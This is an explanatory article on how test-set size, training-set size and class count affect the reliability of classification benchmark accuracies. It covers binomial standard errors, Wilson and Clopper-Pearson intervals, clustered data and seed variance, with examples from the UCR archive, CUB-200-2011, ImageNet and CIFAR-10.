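# How dataset size and class count affect the reliability of benchmark accuracy

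## What a benchmark accuracy estimates

In machine learning, a benchmark is a public dataset with an agreed way of scoring, on which researchers compare methods for the same task. The benchmarks discussed here test classification, in which a program assigns each example, such as a photograph of a bird, to one category, or class, from a fixed list. A learning method works out the rules for doing this from examples that people have labelled with the correct class. The usual measure of success is accuracy, the share of other labelled examples that the resulting program classifies correctly.

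Papers often report accuracies to a tenth of a percentage point and rank methods by them. But each accuracy depends on a finite training set and a finite test set, and a different sample for either set would probably have given a different figure. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) reports that among the most used fifth of the datasets on OpenML, a public repository, more than half have fewer than 1,000 examples in total. It also lists MBPP, a set of 974 programming problems, among small but heavily cited benchmarks.

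### Training set, test set, score

The UCR Time Series Archive, which Eamonn Keogh's laboratory at the University of California, Riverside started in 2002, is a simple example of the procedure. A time series is a sequence of measurements in order, such as a heartbeat trace. *UCR Time Series Classification Archive* (Chen, Keogh and colleagues, 2015) supplies each dataset as a training file, from which the method learns, and a test file, which is used only for scoring. Each row in either file is one example, with a class label followed by the measurements.

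They also include a short program that scores a simple classifier, the one-nearest-neighbour rule. For each test series, the program finds the closest training series, measured point by point, and copies its label. It then counts how many copied labels are correct. On the Synthetic Control dataset, which has 300 training series, 300 test series and six classes, the error rate is 0.12, meaning that 264 of the 300 test series were labelled correctly, an accuracy of 88%.

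Three letters will stand for the shape of a benchmark: n for the number of training examples, m for the number of test examples and C for the number of classes. For Synthetic Control, n = 300, m = 300 and C = 6. If the classifier gets k test examples right, the measured accuracy is

Â = k / m

and it can only move in steps of 1/m. With 300 test examples a step is a third of a percentage point. With 20 it is five points, and then trivial things can move a score. Dau, Bagnall and colleagues (2018), in *The UCR Time Series Archive*, recount how a researcher wrote to them because his results for one of their baseline methods differed from theirs by as much as 6% on some datasets, although the method involves no randomness at all. The cause turned out to be rounding. Their copy of the data had six decimal places and his had eight, and on small test sets this often came down to a single example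 landing in a different class.

### Two quantities behind one number

Training produces a fixed function, the trained classifier. The method is the whole procedure that produced it, including the tuning of settings and any random choices. A reported accuracy of 88% may be meant to describe either the classifier or the method, and these are different claims.

Take the classifier first. Suppose one could try it on every new example that might ever turn up from the same source as the data. The share it would get right is its true accuracy. With S for the training set, f_S for the classifier trained on it, and x for a new example drawn at random whose right class is y,

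A(S) = P( f_S(x) = y )

where P is the probability. Nothing in this definition is random except the new example. The training is over, and S enters only because it determined which function came out.

Now suppose someone else collects another training set of the same size from the same source and runs the same method on it. Out comes a different function with a different true accuracy. The expected accuracy of the method is the average over all such training sets:

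Ā(n) = E[ A(S) ], for random S with n examples

E stands for that average. It also runs over the method's random choices, such as the starting weights of a neural network or the order in which it processes the examples. In any one training run a number called the seed fixes these. (Strictly, then, true accuracy depends on the seed as well as on S; the symbol A(S) leaves the seed out to keep things readable.)

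In an invented example, a biologist trains the same method on three different sets of 16 labelled algae, and the resulting classifiers have true accuracies of 92%, 85% and 96%. If these three are typical, the method's expected accuracy is 91%. Someone who installs the 85% classifier in a microscope will get correct labels 85% of the time, so the average is no use to them. A colleague who wants to train the method on 16 algae of her own needs the 91% rather than the accuracy of any one classifier, and it applies to her only if her algae are about as hard to tell apart as the biologist's.

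Eve and colleagues make the same distinction, in terms of error instead of accuracy. They observe that comparing fixed classifiers may be enough when the aim is deployment, but that the research literature is mostly about learning algorithms. That seems right for most of the benchmarks below, where hardly anybody will use the classifier that a paper trained. It fits less well when many people use one finished system, such as a commercial language model. The training set is then fixed, so A(S) is the quantity of interest to those users.

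Expected accuracy Ā(n) also depends on the training size n, since methods generally do better with more training data. In their 2018 release, Dau and colleagues swapped the training and test sets of fourteen datasets to undo an accidental reversal in 2015. One of these, FordA, went from 1,320 training series and 3,601 test series to 3,601 training series and 1,320 test series. Scores on FordA from the two releases therefore estimate expected accuracy at different training sizes.

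Â is an unbiased estimate of both A(S) and Ā(n). A fixed classifier gets each randomly drawn test example right with probability A(S), so the average of Â over possible test sets is A(S). If the training set and seed also vary, the average of Â is the average of A(S), which is Ā(n). A single Â is typically further from Ā(n) than from A(S), because it depends on the particular training set and seed as well as the test set. Unlimited test examples would determine A(S) exactly but would still leave only one trained classifier from which to judge the method.

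Published figures do not always fit either definition. In *Fair Comparison*, Gwilliam, Teuscher and colleagues (2021) imagine two researchers who each train their network ten times. Researcher A reports the average of the ten accuracies, while researcher B, whose average is lower, reports the best. Readers who do not know this conclude that B has the better method. The best of ten is a poor estimate of anything a reader is likely to want, because if the scores follow a bell curve, it is on average about one and a half standard deviations above their mean. Even A's average is not quite Ā(n). Gwilliam and colleagues trained ten copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on a dataset of bird photographs, and the accuracies averaged 81.46%. Averaging removes most of the effect of the random seed, but all ten runs learned from the same images, so the average still depends on which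 images those were.

All of this assumes that the test examples are new to the method. Dau and colleagues describe how this assumption can fail unnoticed, for instance when a researcher picks default settings already knowing what works on the test data. Tuning on the training data is less of a problem. Eve and colleagues count it as part of the method, so its effects belong in the method's expected accuracy. Caltech, which hosts the bird photographs, warns that some of them also appear in ImageNet, a much larger image collection that researchers commonly use to pretrain networks. The ResNet-50s above started from ImageNet weights, so part of their 81.46% may come from test images that were also in the pretraining data.

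### Standard error and confidence interval

The standard error is the usual way to express how far a measured accuracy may be from the true accuracy. If one trained classifier were scored on thousands of freshly drawn test sets of the same size, its scores would scatter around its true accuracy. The standard error is the standard deviation of those scores, which is roughly the typical distance of a score from the average score.

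Beef, a dataset of food spectra in the UCR archive, has only 30 test examples. *Closed-Form Diffeomorphic Transformations for Time Series Alignment* (2022) introduces a way of aligning time series before classifying them, and reports an accuracy of 70.0% on Beef against 63.3% for each of its two closest rivals, or 21 correct against 19. If the leading classifier's true accuracy is 70%, the standard error with 30 test examples is about 8 percentage points. It would get between 19 and 23 right on about two in three new test sets of that size, so it could easily have scored 63.3%.

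A 95% confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. The usual rule of thumb extends about two standard errors on either side of the measured accuracy, which for 21 right out of 30 gives about 54% to 86%. If many people each drew their own test set and built an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy, or somewhat fewer for test sets as small as 30, where the rule is rough. The 95% describes this long-run rate, so any particular interval may not contain the true accuracy.

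A standard error depends on which parts of an experiment are imagined to be repeated, so the same 70.0% has two. The standard error for this classifier's accuracy reflects the variation from redrawing only the test set. The standard error for the method's expected accuracy also includes the variation from redrawing the training set and the seed. The interval of 54% to 86% covers only test-set variation. When a paper reports a "±" without stating what varied, readers have to guess which standard error is meant, and the difference between the two can be large when n is small.

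### The shapes of real benchmarks

How much either kind of luck matters depends on n, m and C, which vary widely across benchmarks. The table lists five benchmarks used as worked examples.

| Benchmark | n | m | C | Training examples per class | Test examples per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiatomSizeReduction (outlines of single-celled algae) | 16 | 306 | 4 | 1 to 6 | 33 to 94 |
| Beef (food spectra) | 30 | 30 | 5 | 6 on average | 6 on average |
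| StarLightCurves (brightness of stars over time) | 1,000 | 8,236 | 3 | 333 on average | 2,745 on average |
| CUB-200-2011 (photographs of birds) | 5,994 | 5,794 | 200 | 29 or 30 | 11 to 30 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 1,281,167 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 732 to 1,300 | 50 |

DiatomSizeReduction has 19 test examples for every training example, and one of its four classes has a single training example, so a nearest-neighbour rule can recognise that class only by its similarity to one specimen. Gay and Lemaire (2019), in *Should we Reload Time Series Classification Performance Evaluation?*, also object that the class proportions differ between the two sets, with the rare class making up 1 in 16 of the training set and 33 in 306 of the test set. This difference doesn't by itself show that the split is bad, because about half of all random draws of 16 from these algae would contain at most one member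 of that class. A training set of 16 is too small to give stable class proportions.

Beef has small training and test sets, and each test spectrum is worth 3.3 percentage points of accuracy. Dau and colleagues call it the smallest dataset in the archive and StarLightCurves the largest, but the sizes listed in *Closed-Form Diffeomorphic Transformations for Time Series Alignment* contradict both claims. BeetleFly and BirdChicken have 20 training and 20 test examples each, and ElectricDevices has 16,637 examples in total. StarLightCurves is still the largest of the three time-series datasets in the table. Its test set is eight times the size of its training set, so the score is a much better estimate of the one trained classifier's accuracy than of the method's.

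These cases are not unusual in the archive. According to *Deep learning for time series classification* (2018), 20 of the 85 archive datasets it covers have 50 or fewer training examples, and the number of classes ranges from 2 to 60. Gay and Lemaire report that the training set makes up between 1.6% and 81% of the data. Dau and colleagues deliberately made the test set larger than the training set in most of the datasets they added in 2018, because labelled training data is usually expensive in practice.

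CUB-200-2011, the bird dataset from the ResNet-50 example, is fairly large in total but has few photographs per class. *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, by Wah, Branson and colleagues, describes 11,788 photographs of 200 species, about 60 for most species. Some of the species are nearly indistinguishable even to expert birdwatchers. The split on Hugging Face's *Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB-200-2011)* page assigns roughly half of each species' photographs to training and half to testing, which leaves about 30 training photographs per species and, for at least one species, only 11 test photographs.

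ImageNet has about 26 training images for every test image, the reverse of DiatomSizeReduction, where test images outnumber training images. Its 50,000 test images are plenty for estimating overall accuracy, but there are only 50 per class. These images were originally meant for validation. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) describes a separate test set of 100,000 images, but its labels are not public, so researchers commonly score on the validation images instead. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026), for example, does this, setting aside 50,000 of the training images for tuning and fitting its models to the other 1,231,167. By the definition of a method used here, n is still 1,281,167, because the tuning images helped to produce the classifier.

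## Error from a finite test set

Beef has 30 test spectra and ImageNet has 50,000 validation images, so an ImageNet score should usually be much closer to a classifier's true accuracy than a Beef score. A short calculation of test-set noise gives the size of this difference. Test-set noise is how much a single trained classifier's score would change if someone drew a new test set of the same size.

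### The binomial standard error

Give each test example a 1 if the classifier labels it correctly and a 0 if it does not. For an example drawn at random, the 1 comes up with probability A, which is short here for the true accuracy A(S). The variance of this result is its average squared distance from the mean, A. The distance is 1 − A with probability A, and A with probability 1 − A, so the variance is

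A(1 − A)² + (1 − A)A² = A(1 − A)

Variances of independent results add up. The number of correct labels, k, therefore has variance mA(1 − A), and dividing k by m to get the measured accuracy Â divides the variance by m². The standard error is the square root of what remains:

SE(Â) = √( A(1 − A) / m )

Statisticians call the distribution of k binomial. The number of heads in m tosses of a biased coin follows the same distribution. For a classifier with a true accuracy of 90%, the formula gives these values:

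| Benchmark | m | Standard error (points) | 1.96 standard errors (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beef | 30 | 5.5 | 10.7 |
| DiatomSizeReduction | 306 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| StarLightCurves | 8,236 | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| ImageNet (validation images) | 50,000 | 0.13 | 0.26 |

The standard error shrinks only with the square root of m. StarLightCurves has 27 times as many test examples as DiatomSizeReduction, but at the same accuracy its standard error is only about five times smaller. The formula doesn't include n or C, although C matters a good deal when accuracy is estimated separately for each class. The standard error also depends on the accuracy itself. With 30 test examples, it is 9.1 points for a classifier that is right half the time and 1.8 points for one that is right 99% of the time.

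Kottke, Schellinger and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this noise in *Limitations of Assessing Active Learning Performance at Runtime*. They trained one classifier on an easy artificial problem with two classes, then scored it on 1,000 random test sets at each of four sizes, from 5 to 100 examples. The best possible classifier for this problem is right about 93% of the time, but it would still score 100% on about 71% of five-example test sets. A perfect score on five examples is therefore weak evidence of a classifier's true accuracy.

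The formula applies when the test examples are independent of one another, come from the population of interest, and were not used to choose the classifier.

A larger test set does not correct the error when the examples come from the wrong population, because the score converges to the wrong value. Kottke and colleagues drew labelled sets of 30 examples only from near the boundary between their two classes, where the classes are hardest to tell apart. Accuracy estimates from these sets were far too low, while sets drawn well away from the boundary gave estimates that were too high.

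Choosing a classifier by its test score violates the last premise. Dau and colleagues give the example of a researcher who stops training when test accuracy peaks. Suppose someone tries twenty settings on the same 30 test examples, and every resulting classifier has a true accuracy of 90%. If their mistakes are unrelated, there is a 58% chance that at least one scores 30 out of 30. In practice the classifiers will share many mistakes, which lowers that chance, but the best score still overestimates true accuracy on average.

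### Three ways to draw the interval

The formula needs the true accuracy A, which nobody knows. The usual way out is to put the measured accuracy in its place, which gives the normal interval (also called the Wald interval):

Â ± 1.96 √( Â(1 − Â) / m )

The normal-approximation interval is unreliable when measured accuracy is near 100%. If a classifier gets 30 out of 30 right, Â(1 − Â) is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. But a classifier with a true accuracy of 90% gets 30 out of 30 on about 4% of test sets, so the result can't rule out 90%, let alone 95%.

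The statistician Edwin Wilson published a better interval in 1927. It keeps A unknown and collects every value of A for which the measured accuracy lies within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error worked out at that A. Solving the resulting quadratic equation, with z = 1.96, gives

(k + z²/2) / (m + z²) ± z / (m + z²) · √( mÂ(1 − Â) + z²/4 )

Since z² is close to 4, the middle of the Wilson interval is roughly the accuracy after adding two right and two wrong answers to the results. When all m answers are right, the lower end simplifies to m / (m + z²), which is 88.6% for 30 out of 30.

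Clopper and Pearson's 1934 interval is calculated directly from the binomial distribution. If a model gets k of m test examples right, the lower end of its 95% interval is the accuracy at which it would get k or more right 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the accuracy at which it would get k or fewer right 2.5% of the time. For a perfect score, the lower end is 0.025^(1/m) (Thulin, 2013, *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*), which is 88.4% for 30 out of 30.

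| Correct out of 30 | Normal | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 53.6% to 86.4% | 52.1% to 83.3% | 50.6% to 85.3% |
| 27 | 79.3% to 100.7% | 74.4% to 96.5% | 73.5% to 97.9% |
| 30 | 100% to 100% | 88.6% to 100% | 88.4% to 100% |

The normal interval for 27 correct extends past 100%, but its lower end is a more serious problem. Going through every possible score shows how often each method's interval contains the true accuracy. For a classifier with a true accuracy of 90% and 30 test examples, the normal interval excludes 90% whenever the score is 29, 30, or 22 and below. It contains the true value on only 81% of test sets, well below the nominal 95%, while Wilson's interval contains it on 97% and Clopper–Pearson's on 99%. The normal interval does badly because a score above the true accuracy also lowers the estimated standard error, so the scores furthest above the true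 accuracy get the narrowest intervals.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0 and 100% and simulated 200 sets of results for each one, at 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Even at 100 questions, the 95% interval based on the normal approximation contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, while Wilson's interval and a simple Bayesian interval performed well at every size.

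Bootstrapping has the same problem. It resamples the test results with replacement and measures how much the score varies. If a model gets 30 out of 30 answers right, every resample is also perfect, so the basic bootstrap gives an interval of zero width. In simulations of evaluations with fewer than 100 cases, Arawjo (2026, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*) found bootstrap intervals overconfident in nearly every setting, and recommends Wilson's interval for right-or-wrong scores. Anglin (2026, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*) tested several methods on samples of 10 to 250 and found the normal interval and the basic bootstrap the least accurate.

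Clopper–Pearson guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true accuracy, and Thulin notes that some regulators require it for that reason. He calculates that the guarantee widens the interval by about 1/m on average for m test examples, or roughly 3 percentage points with 30 examples. The guarantee is rarely worth the extra width when comparing research methods, so Wilson's interval is the better default. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, recommend Wilson's interval or a similar Bayesian one for samples of up to 40. For larger samples, they accept the shortcut of adding two right and two wrong answers and then using the normal formula.

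Perfect scores are uncertain too, especially on small test sets. Dau and colleagues list twelve archive datasets as "solved", meaning that at least one algorithm had reached 100% accuracy on them. They include BirdChicken, with 20 test examples, and Synthetic Control, with 300. For a perfect score, the lower end of Wilson's interval is 83.9% on BirdChicken and 98.7% on Synthetic Control. Both bounds are optimistic, because a perfect score by the best of many algorithms is partly due to selection.

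### One example at a time

Readers can use the step size of 1/m, which is 3.3 points on Beef, to check a published accuracy. *Beyond Anatomy* (2026), a paper on automatic autism classification, does this for a test set of 60 people, where each person changes the accuracy by 1.67 points. An accuracy of 95.0% corresponds to 57 correct answers, and 73.3% corresponds to 44. No number of correct answers gives 84.0%, since 50 gives 83.3% and 51 gives 85.0%, so that figure must come from averaging or from a different number of people.

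The step size also explains how rounding the data could shift scores in the UCR archive by as much as 6 points. The scores came from a nearest-neighbour rule using dynamic time warping, a distance that lets one series stretch in time to match another. When two training series from different classes are almost equally near a test series, the seventh decimal place can determine which is nearer, and therefore which label is predicted. On a test set of 30 examples, like Beef's, 6 points is about two changed labels. In the worst case, then, rounding moved a score about as far as drawing a new test set of that size typically would. The curators investigated the difference because the method has no random element, so two scores on the same test set should have matched exactly.

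Because measured accuracy changes in steps, the normal interval is erratic even on fairly large test sets. Brown and colleagues calculated how often it contains a true proportion of 0.005, which could be a classifier's error rate. It does so 94.5% of the time with 591 test examples but 79.2% of the time with 592. At 592 examples, the interval for a classifier that makes exactly one mistake ends just below 0.5%, so it misses the true error rate. A classifier with a true error rate of 0.5% makes exactly one mistake on about 15% of test sets of that size.

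### Recordings from the same person or object

Independence is the premise that real datasets break most easily. If a test set contains many heartbeats from each of a few patients, a classifier that struggles with one patient's heart will probably get many of that patient's beats wrong together. Suppose each person contributes b test examples, and the results on any two examples from the same person have correlation ρ. The variances no longer simply add, and the standard error becomes

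SE(Â) = √( A(1 − A) / m · (1 + (b − 1)ρ) )

so the m examples are worth only m / (1 + (b − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 100 examples per person, a correlation of just 0.05 cuts their worth to about a sixth.

Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) constructed an example with 700 recorded segments from 10 people, three of whom supplied most of the segments. The classifier gets 85.7% of segments right. Wilson's interval, which treats the segments as independent, runs from 82.9% to 88.1%. *Performance metrics in machine learning* also reports an interval from resampling whole people, which runs from 67.7% to 91.6%. This is 4.6 times as wide, about what 33 independent segments would give. The average of the ten people's accuracies is only 69.1%, so the pooled score mostly reflects the three people with many segments. The example is artificial, and how much such clustering matters in a real dataset depends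 on how much people differ.

Anglin simulated texts nested within authors and found that shrinking the sample size in this way is not enough. The multiplier 1.96 also has to grow, because the spread between people is poorly known when there are few of them. For ten people it would be about 2.26. Bowyer and colleagues tested the standard correction for clustered questions, such as several questions about one passage, and found that its intervals were still too narrow on small benchmarks. Of the methods they compared, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters was reliable at every size.

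A worse problem arises when the same person or object appears in both the training set and the test set. In *Sample Size Planning for Classification Models*, Beleites, Neugebauer and colleagues (2013) used about 2,550 light-scattering spectra of single cells, of five types, from only five donors and five laboratory batches. When they divided the spectra at random between training and testing, the classifier recognised 91% of the cells from one breast cancer line. When they kept all the spectra from each donor or batch in the same set, it recognised 31%, not far above the roughly 20% expected from guessing. The random split apparently gave the higher figure because the classifier had learned what each batch looked like.

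No interval would have revealed this, since the score itself was wrong for anyone who wants to classify cells from a new batch. Dau and colleagues guarded against the same effect in a dataset for detecting fraudulent alcohol by not putting recordings of the same bottle in both the training and test sets. Otherwise a classifier might have learned to recognise bottles instead of alcohol levels.

### How many test examples are enough

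Turning the formula round gives the test size needed for a chosen margin of error h:

m = 1.96² · A(1 − A) / h²

*A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) calculates that a margin of 5 points at an expected accuracy of 80% requires about 246 examples. At 90% accuracy, a margin of 1 point requires about 3,460 examples. Papers often report results to a tenth of a point, and a margin that small requires about 346,000 examples, or seven times ImageNet's validation set. Planning with Wilson's interval raises the numbers slightly. Baygin and colleagues find that at 95% accuracy, a margin of 2 points requires 480 examples and a margin of 1 point requires 1,840.

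Beleites and colleagues recommend 75 to 100 independent test cases for a classifier that is good but not perfect. This count applies to each class of interest, because they were measuring the share of one class that a classifier recognises. It allows only modest precision. With 90 of 100 cases right, their interval runs from 83% to 94%, which in their application meant anything from quite bad to really good. For an interval 10 percentage points wide in total, they ask for 141 cases if the true figure is 90% and 153 if it is 89%.

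The number of test cases needed to show that a classifier exceeds a fixed accuracy threshold depends heavily on a guess about its true accuracy, which the test is supposed to measure. *KinyaMed* (2026), which sets out requirements for a text collection, calculates how many cases give an 80% chance that the lower end of the Clopper–Pearson interval exceeds the threshold. For a threshold of 82% and a true accuracy of 86%, it takes 710 cases. For a threshold of 91%, it takes 365 if the true accuracy is 95%, but 1,535 if it is 93%. These counts assume independent cases, but the collection's rows came from a small stock of seed phrases, so its effective size is closer to the number of phrases.

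Measuring the error rate of a very accurate classifier takes a large test set. For handwritten character recognition, Guyon, Makhoul and colleagues (1998), in *What size test set gives good error rate estimates?*, concluded that an error rate of about 1% calls for 10,000 independent test characters. The binomial formula then gives a standard error of 0.1 points, a tenth of the error rate. They suggest collecting 100 characters from each of 100 writers. But if a recogniser's mistakes had a correlation of even 0.01 within a writer, those 10,000 characters would give only about the same precision as 5,000 independent ones.

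Many current tests of language models are much smaller than this, often because expert-written questions are expensive. Bowyer and colleagues list MLE-bench, with 75 machine-learning competitions, and the AIME, a mathematics contest with 15 problems. Arawjo's software reports no statistics below 15 cases, so the AIME just meets its minimum. Each AIME problem accounts for 6.7 percentage points of accuracy, and even for a model that solves all 15, the lower end of Wilson's interval is 80%.

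## Variation from a small training set

Every interval so far applies to a single trained classifier. With only a few training examples, using a different training set or seed can change the score much more than using a different test set would.

### Two terms in the variance of a score

Suppose researchers repeat a benchmark many times, each time drawing n new training examples and a new seed, training a classifier, and scoring it on m new test examples. The scores vary because both the classifiers and the test sets differ. By the law of total variance, the variance of all the scores equals the average variance of a single classifier's scores across test sets plus the variance of the classifiers' average scores.

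One classifier's scores have the binomial variance A(S)(1 − A(S))/m, and their average is its true accuracy, A(S). This gives

Var(Â) = E[ A(S)(1 − A(S)) ] / m + Var( A(S) )

The first term is test-set noise, averaged over the classifiers that the method might produce. The second is training-set variation, which here includes the effect of the seed. The test size m appears only in the first term, so adding test examples can't reduce the second.

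DiatomSizeReduction, with 16 training and 306 test examples, is the kind of dataset where this matters. Suppose a method's expected accuracy at this size is 90% and the standard deviation of A(S) is 5 points, close to the 5.6 points among the biologist's three invented algae classifiers. The average of A(S)(1 − A(S)) equals Ā(1 − Ā) − Var(A(S)), which is 0.09 − 0.0025 = 0.0875. Dividing by m and taking square roots gives these standard deviations, in percentage points:

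| Test examples | Test-set noise | Training-set variation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5.4 | 5.0 | 7.4 |
| 306 | 1.7 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 30,600 | 0.2 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

A test set 100 times larger lowers the total standard deviation only from 5.3 points to 5.0. The test-set and training-set variances are equal at m = 0.0875/0.0025 = 35 test examples, and beyond that the training set is the larger source of error. A 95% interval based on test-set noise alone would extend about 3.3 points either side of the score, but an interval for the method's expected accuracy would have to extend about 10.

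Training-set variation tends to be large when n is small because each example matters more. In another invented case, a tenth of algae have an unusual outline, and a classifier reaches 95% accuracy if its training set includes at least one of these and 80% otherwise. A random training set of 16 includes none about 18.5% of the time, which gives A(S) a standard deviation of 5.8 points. A training set of 64 includes none about once in 850 draws, and the standard deviation is 0.5 points. Real methods improve more gradually, but their accuracy varies for the same reason.

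### Training examples, seeds and tuning

The true accuracy can change with the training examples, the seed, or the settings that tuning selects. If we ignore tuning, the law of total variance splits Var(A(S)) into the variance between training sets after averaging over seeds and the average variance between seeds on the same training set.

Many papers report the average accuracy, with its standard error, of several runs that use different seeds but share the benchmark's one training set. If the choice of training examples contributes a standard deviation of 4 points and the seed contributes 3, averaging ten such runs leaves a standard error of √(4² + 3²/10) = 4.1 points, even with an unlimited test set. The ten scores differ only because of the seed, so the usual calculation gives 3/√10 = 0.95 points, less than a quarter of the true error. With a hundred seeds, the reported standard error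 would fall to 0.3 points, but the true one would fall only to 4.0.

The nearest-neighbour rule has no randomness, so ten runs on the same training set give identical scores and a standard error of zero. That standard error leaves out the variation from the choice of training set, since training on a different set of sixteen algae would have produced a different classifier.

Seeds also affect tuning. Settings are usually chosen by how well they perform on a small validation set held out from the training data, and a different random search or validation set can lead to a different choice. Repeating only the final training run leaves that choice fixed. *Overcoming Labelled Data Scarcity for Defect Classification in Scanning Tunneling Microscopy* (2025) trained each model 50 times with different starting weights and separately measured the effect of different training and validation splits.

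### The sources compared on five tasks

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, compared these sources on five tasks. Three were classification tasks:

- CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, with a network called VGG11.
- SST-2, about 68,000 entries from film reviews, each either positive or negative, with the language model BERT.
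- RTE, about 2,500 pairs of texts, where BERT has to decide whether the first implies the second.

The others were labelling every pixel in 2,913 photographs and predicting how strongly protein fragments bind to molecules of the immune system.

For each source of variation, they trained 200 times, changing only that source. To vary the data, they drew a training set at random with replacement and tested on examples the draw had left out. For tuning, they ran each of three search methods 20 times, with up to 200 trials per search.

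Redrawing the data produced the most variance. Changing the starting weights generally produced less than half as much. Changing the order of the training examples had an effect of similar size to changing the weights, as did the tuning searches on average. Most searches settled within 50 trials, so longer ones would probably not have made the results more consistent. The sources interact, so their variances don't simply add up.

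Each redraw of the data changed the test set as well as the training set, so the spread in accuracy doesn't measure training-set variation alone. On the three classification tasks, the spread was close to the binomial standard error for the size of the test set, so test-set noise probably accounts for most of it and the choice of training examples for little. That is plausible for CIFAR-10 and SST-2, which have tens of thousands of training examples, but it is weak evidence about how much accuracy would vary with a training set of 16.

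The study's result on repeated runs is more directly useful. Runs that share a training set, a test set or tuned settings also share whatever luck came with them. If the scores have variance σ² and any two have correlation ρ, the average of k runs has variance

σ²/k + ((k − 1)/k) ρσ²

The second part doesn't go away as k grows. In the invented example above, where σ² is 25 and ρ is 16/25, ten runs give 2.5 + 14.4 = 16.9, or about 4.1 squared. When Bouthillier and colleagues changed only the starting weights, up to 100 runs were never worth more than about two fully independent repetitions. Redrawing the data, with or without new starting weights, did better. Changing everything except the tuned settings made 100 runs worth between 2 and 100 independent ones, depending on the task. Those 100 runs took 21 hours of computing, compared with 1,070 hours for 100 repetitions that each included new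 tuning.

### Sixty thousand runs on one training set

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, studied how much the seed changes a classifier's true accuracy, as opposed to its test score. Jordan trained a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10, with the usual 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, for four different numbers of epochs (passes over the training images). There were 60,000 runs at each number of epochs, and only the seed changed among them.

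| Epochs | Standard deviation of test accuracy (points) | Best run minus worst run (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (untrained) | 1.87 | 13.2 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 6.6 |
| 16 | 0.19 | 1.7 |
| 64 | 0.15 | 1.4 |

At 64 epochs the average accuracy was 94.42%, and some seeds passed 95%. To test whether those seeds had produced better networks, Jordan split the test set into two halves of 5,000 images. The quarter of runs with the highest accuracy on the first half beat the average by only 0.02 points on the second. The single best run on the first half was not above average on the second. Training repeatedly and keeping the best score would therefore have amounted to fitting the test set.

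The networks were about equally good, but they made different mistakes on borderline images. One test image was classified correctly in 36.2% of runs and another in 60.7%. If the two results were independent, both would be right in 21.97% of runs, and the actual figure was 21.83%. Suppose a share ε of runs gets a given test image wrong. If mistakes on different images are independent, the variance of test accuracy between runs is

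(1/m²) Σ ε(1 − ε)

with the sum running over all m test images. This predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points at 64 epochs, against an observed 0.149. Any excess means that mistakes tend to come together, as they would if some networks were better overall. Jordan proves that this excess, multiplied by m/(m − 1), is an unbiased estimate of the variance in true accuracy between seeds. At 64 epochs its square root is only 0.033 points. The result was almost the same, 0.034 points, for 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet.

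At that spread, a test set would need roughly 480,000 images for the seed to contribute as much variance as the choice of test images. The observed 0.15 points is smaller than the binomial standard error, which is 0.23 points for this accuracy and test size. The binomial formula includes the effect of drawing harder or easier images, but every run here used the same test images. The variation between seeds is thus mostly part of test-set noise, and adding the two would count it twice.

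All 60,000 networks at each setting learned from the same 50,000 images. The experiment shows that the seed hardly affects true accuracy in this setting, but it can't show how much accuracy would change with a different set of 50,000 training images.

Changing the seed can sometimes produce real differences in accuracy. After only 4 epochs, the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.52 points, nearly all of the observed 0.56, so a lucky run at that stage really was better. Fine-tuning, which trains an already trained model further on a new task, can also be unstable. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on 3,668 sentence pairs to recognise whether two sentences mean the same thing. True accuracy varied between seeds by an estimated 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 points for BERT-Large, whose test accuracy could differ by more than 15 points. Using validation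 data to pick the best of several runs is therefore sensible for BERT-Large but has almost no benefit for the smaller model.

Accuracy also varies more between seeds when the test data differ from the training data. The true accuracy of the same ImageNet networks varied by 0.257 points on ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of sketch-like images, more than seven times as much as on ordinary ImageNet photographs. In *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) found a similar effect in language models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy was nearly the same across ten seeds on the standard test sets, but differed by up to 10 points on a test of numerical reasoning and 4 points on a test of grammar. Many items in such tests resemble one another, so a small change in the model flips its answers to all of them together. The mistakes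 are then far from independent, much as they were for heartbeats from the same patient.

### Predicting the variation between seeds

Jordan also derives how large the variation between seeds should be from a regularity called class-wise calibration. For example, among images that 30% of the trained networks label "cat", about 30% are cats. This holds only approximately in practice, but with two classes it leads to a simple formula.

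Let q be the share of runs that put an image in the first class. By calibration, the image belongs there with probability q. A run is wrong if it chooses the first class for an image of the second, which has probability q(1 − q), or the second class for an image of the first, which has the same probability. The error rate e is therefore the average of 2q(1 − q). Whether a run gets the image right varies between runs like a coin toss, with variance q(1 − q) whichever class is correct. So the average variance per image is exactly e/2, and for a test set of m images the expected variance between seeds is

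e/(2m) + (1 − 1/m) Var(A)

where Var(A) is the variance in true accuracy between seeds on this training set. When that is close to zero, only e/(2m) remains. For a two-class test with 1,000 examples and a 10% error rate, it gives a standard deviation of 0.7 points between seeds, even if every network is equally good. To check the formula, Jordan turned CIFAR-10 into 511 two-class problems by dividing its ten classes into two groups in every possible way. The predictions accounted for 99.6% of the differences in variance between these problems.

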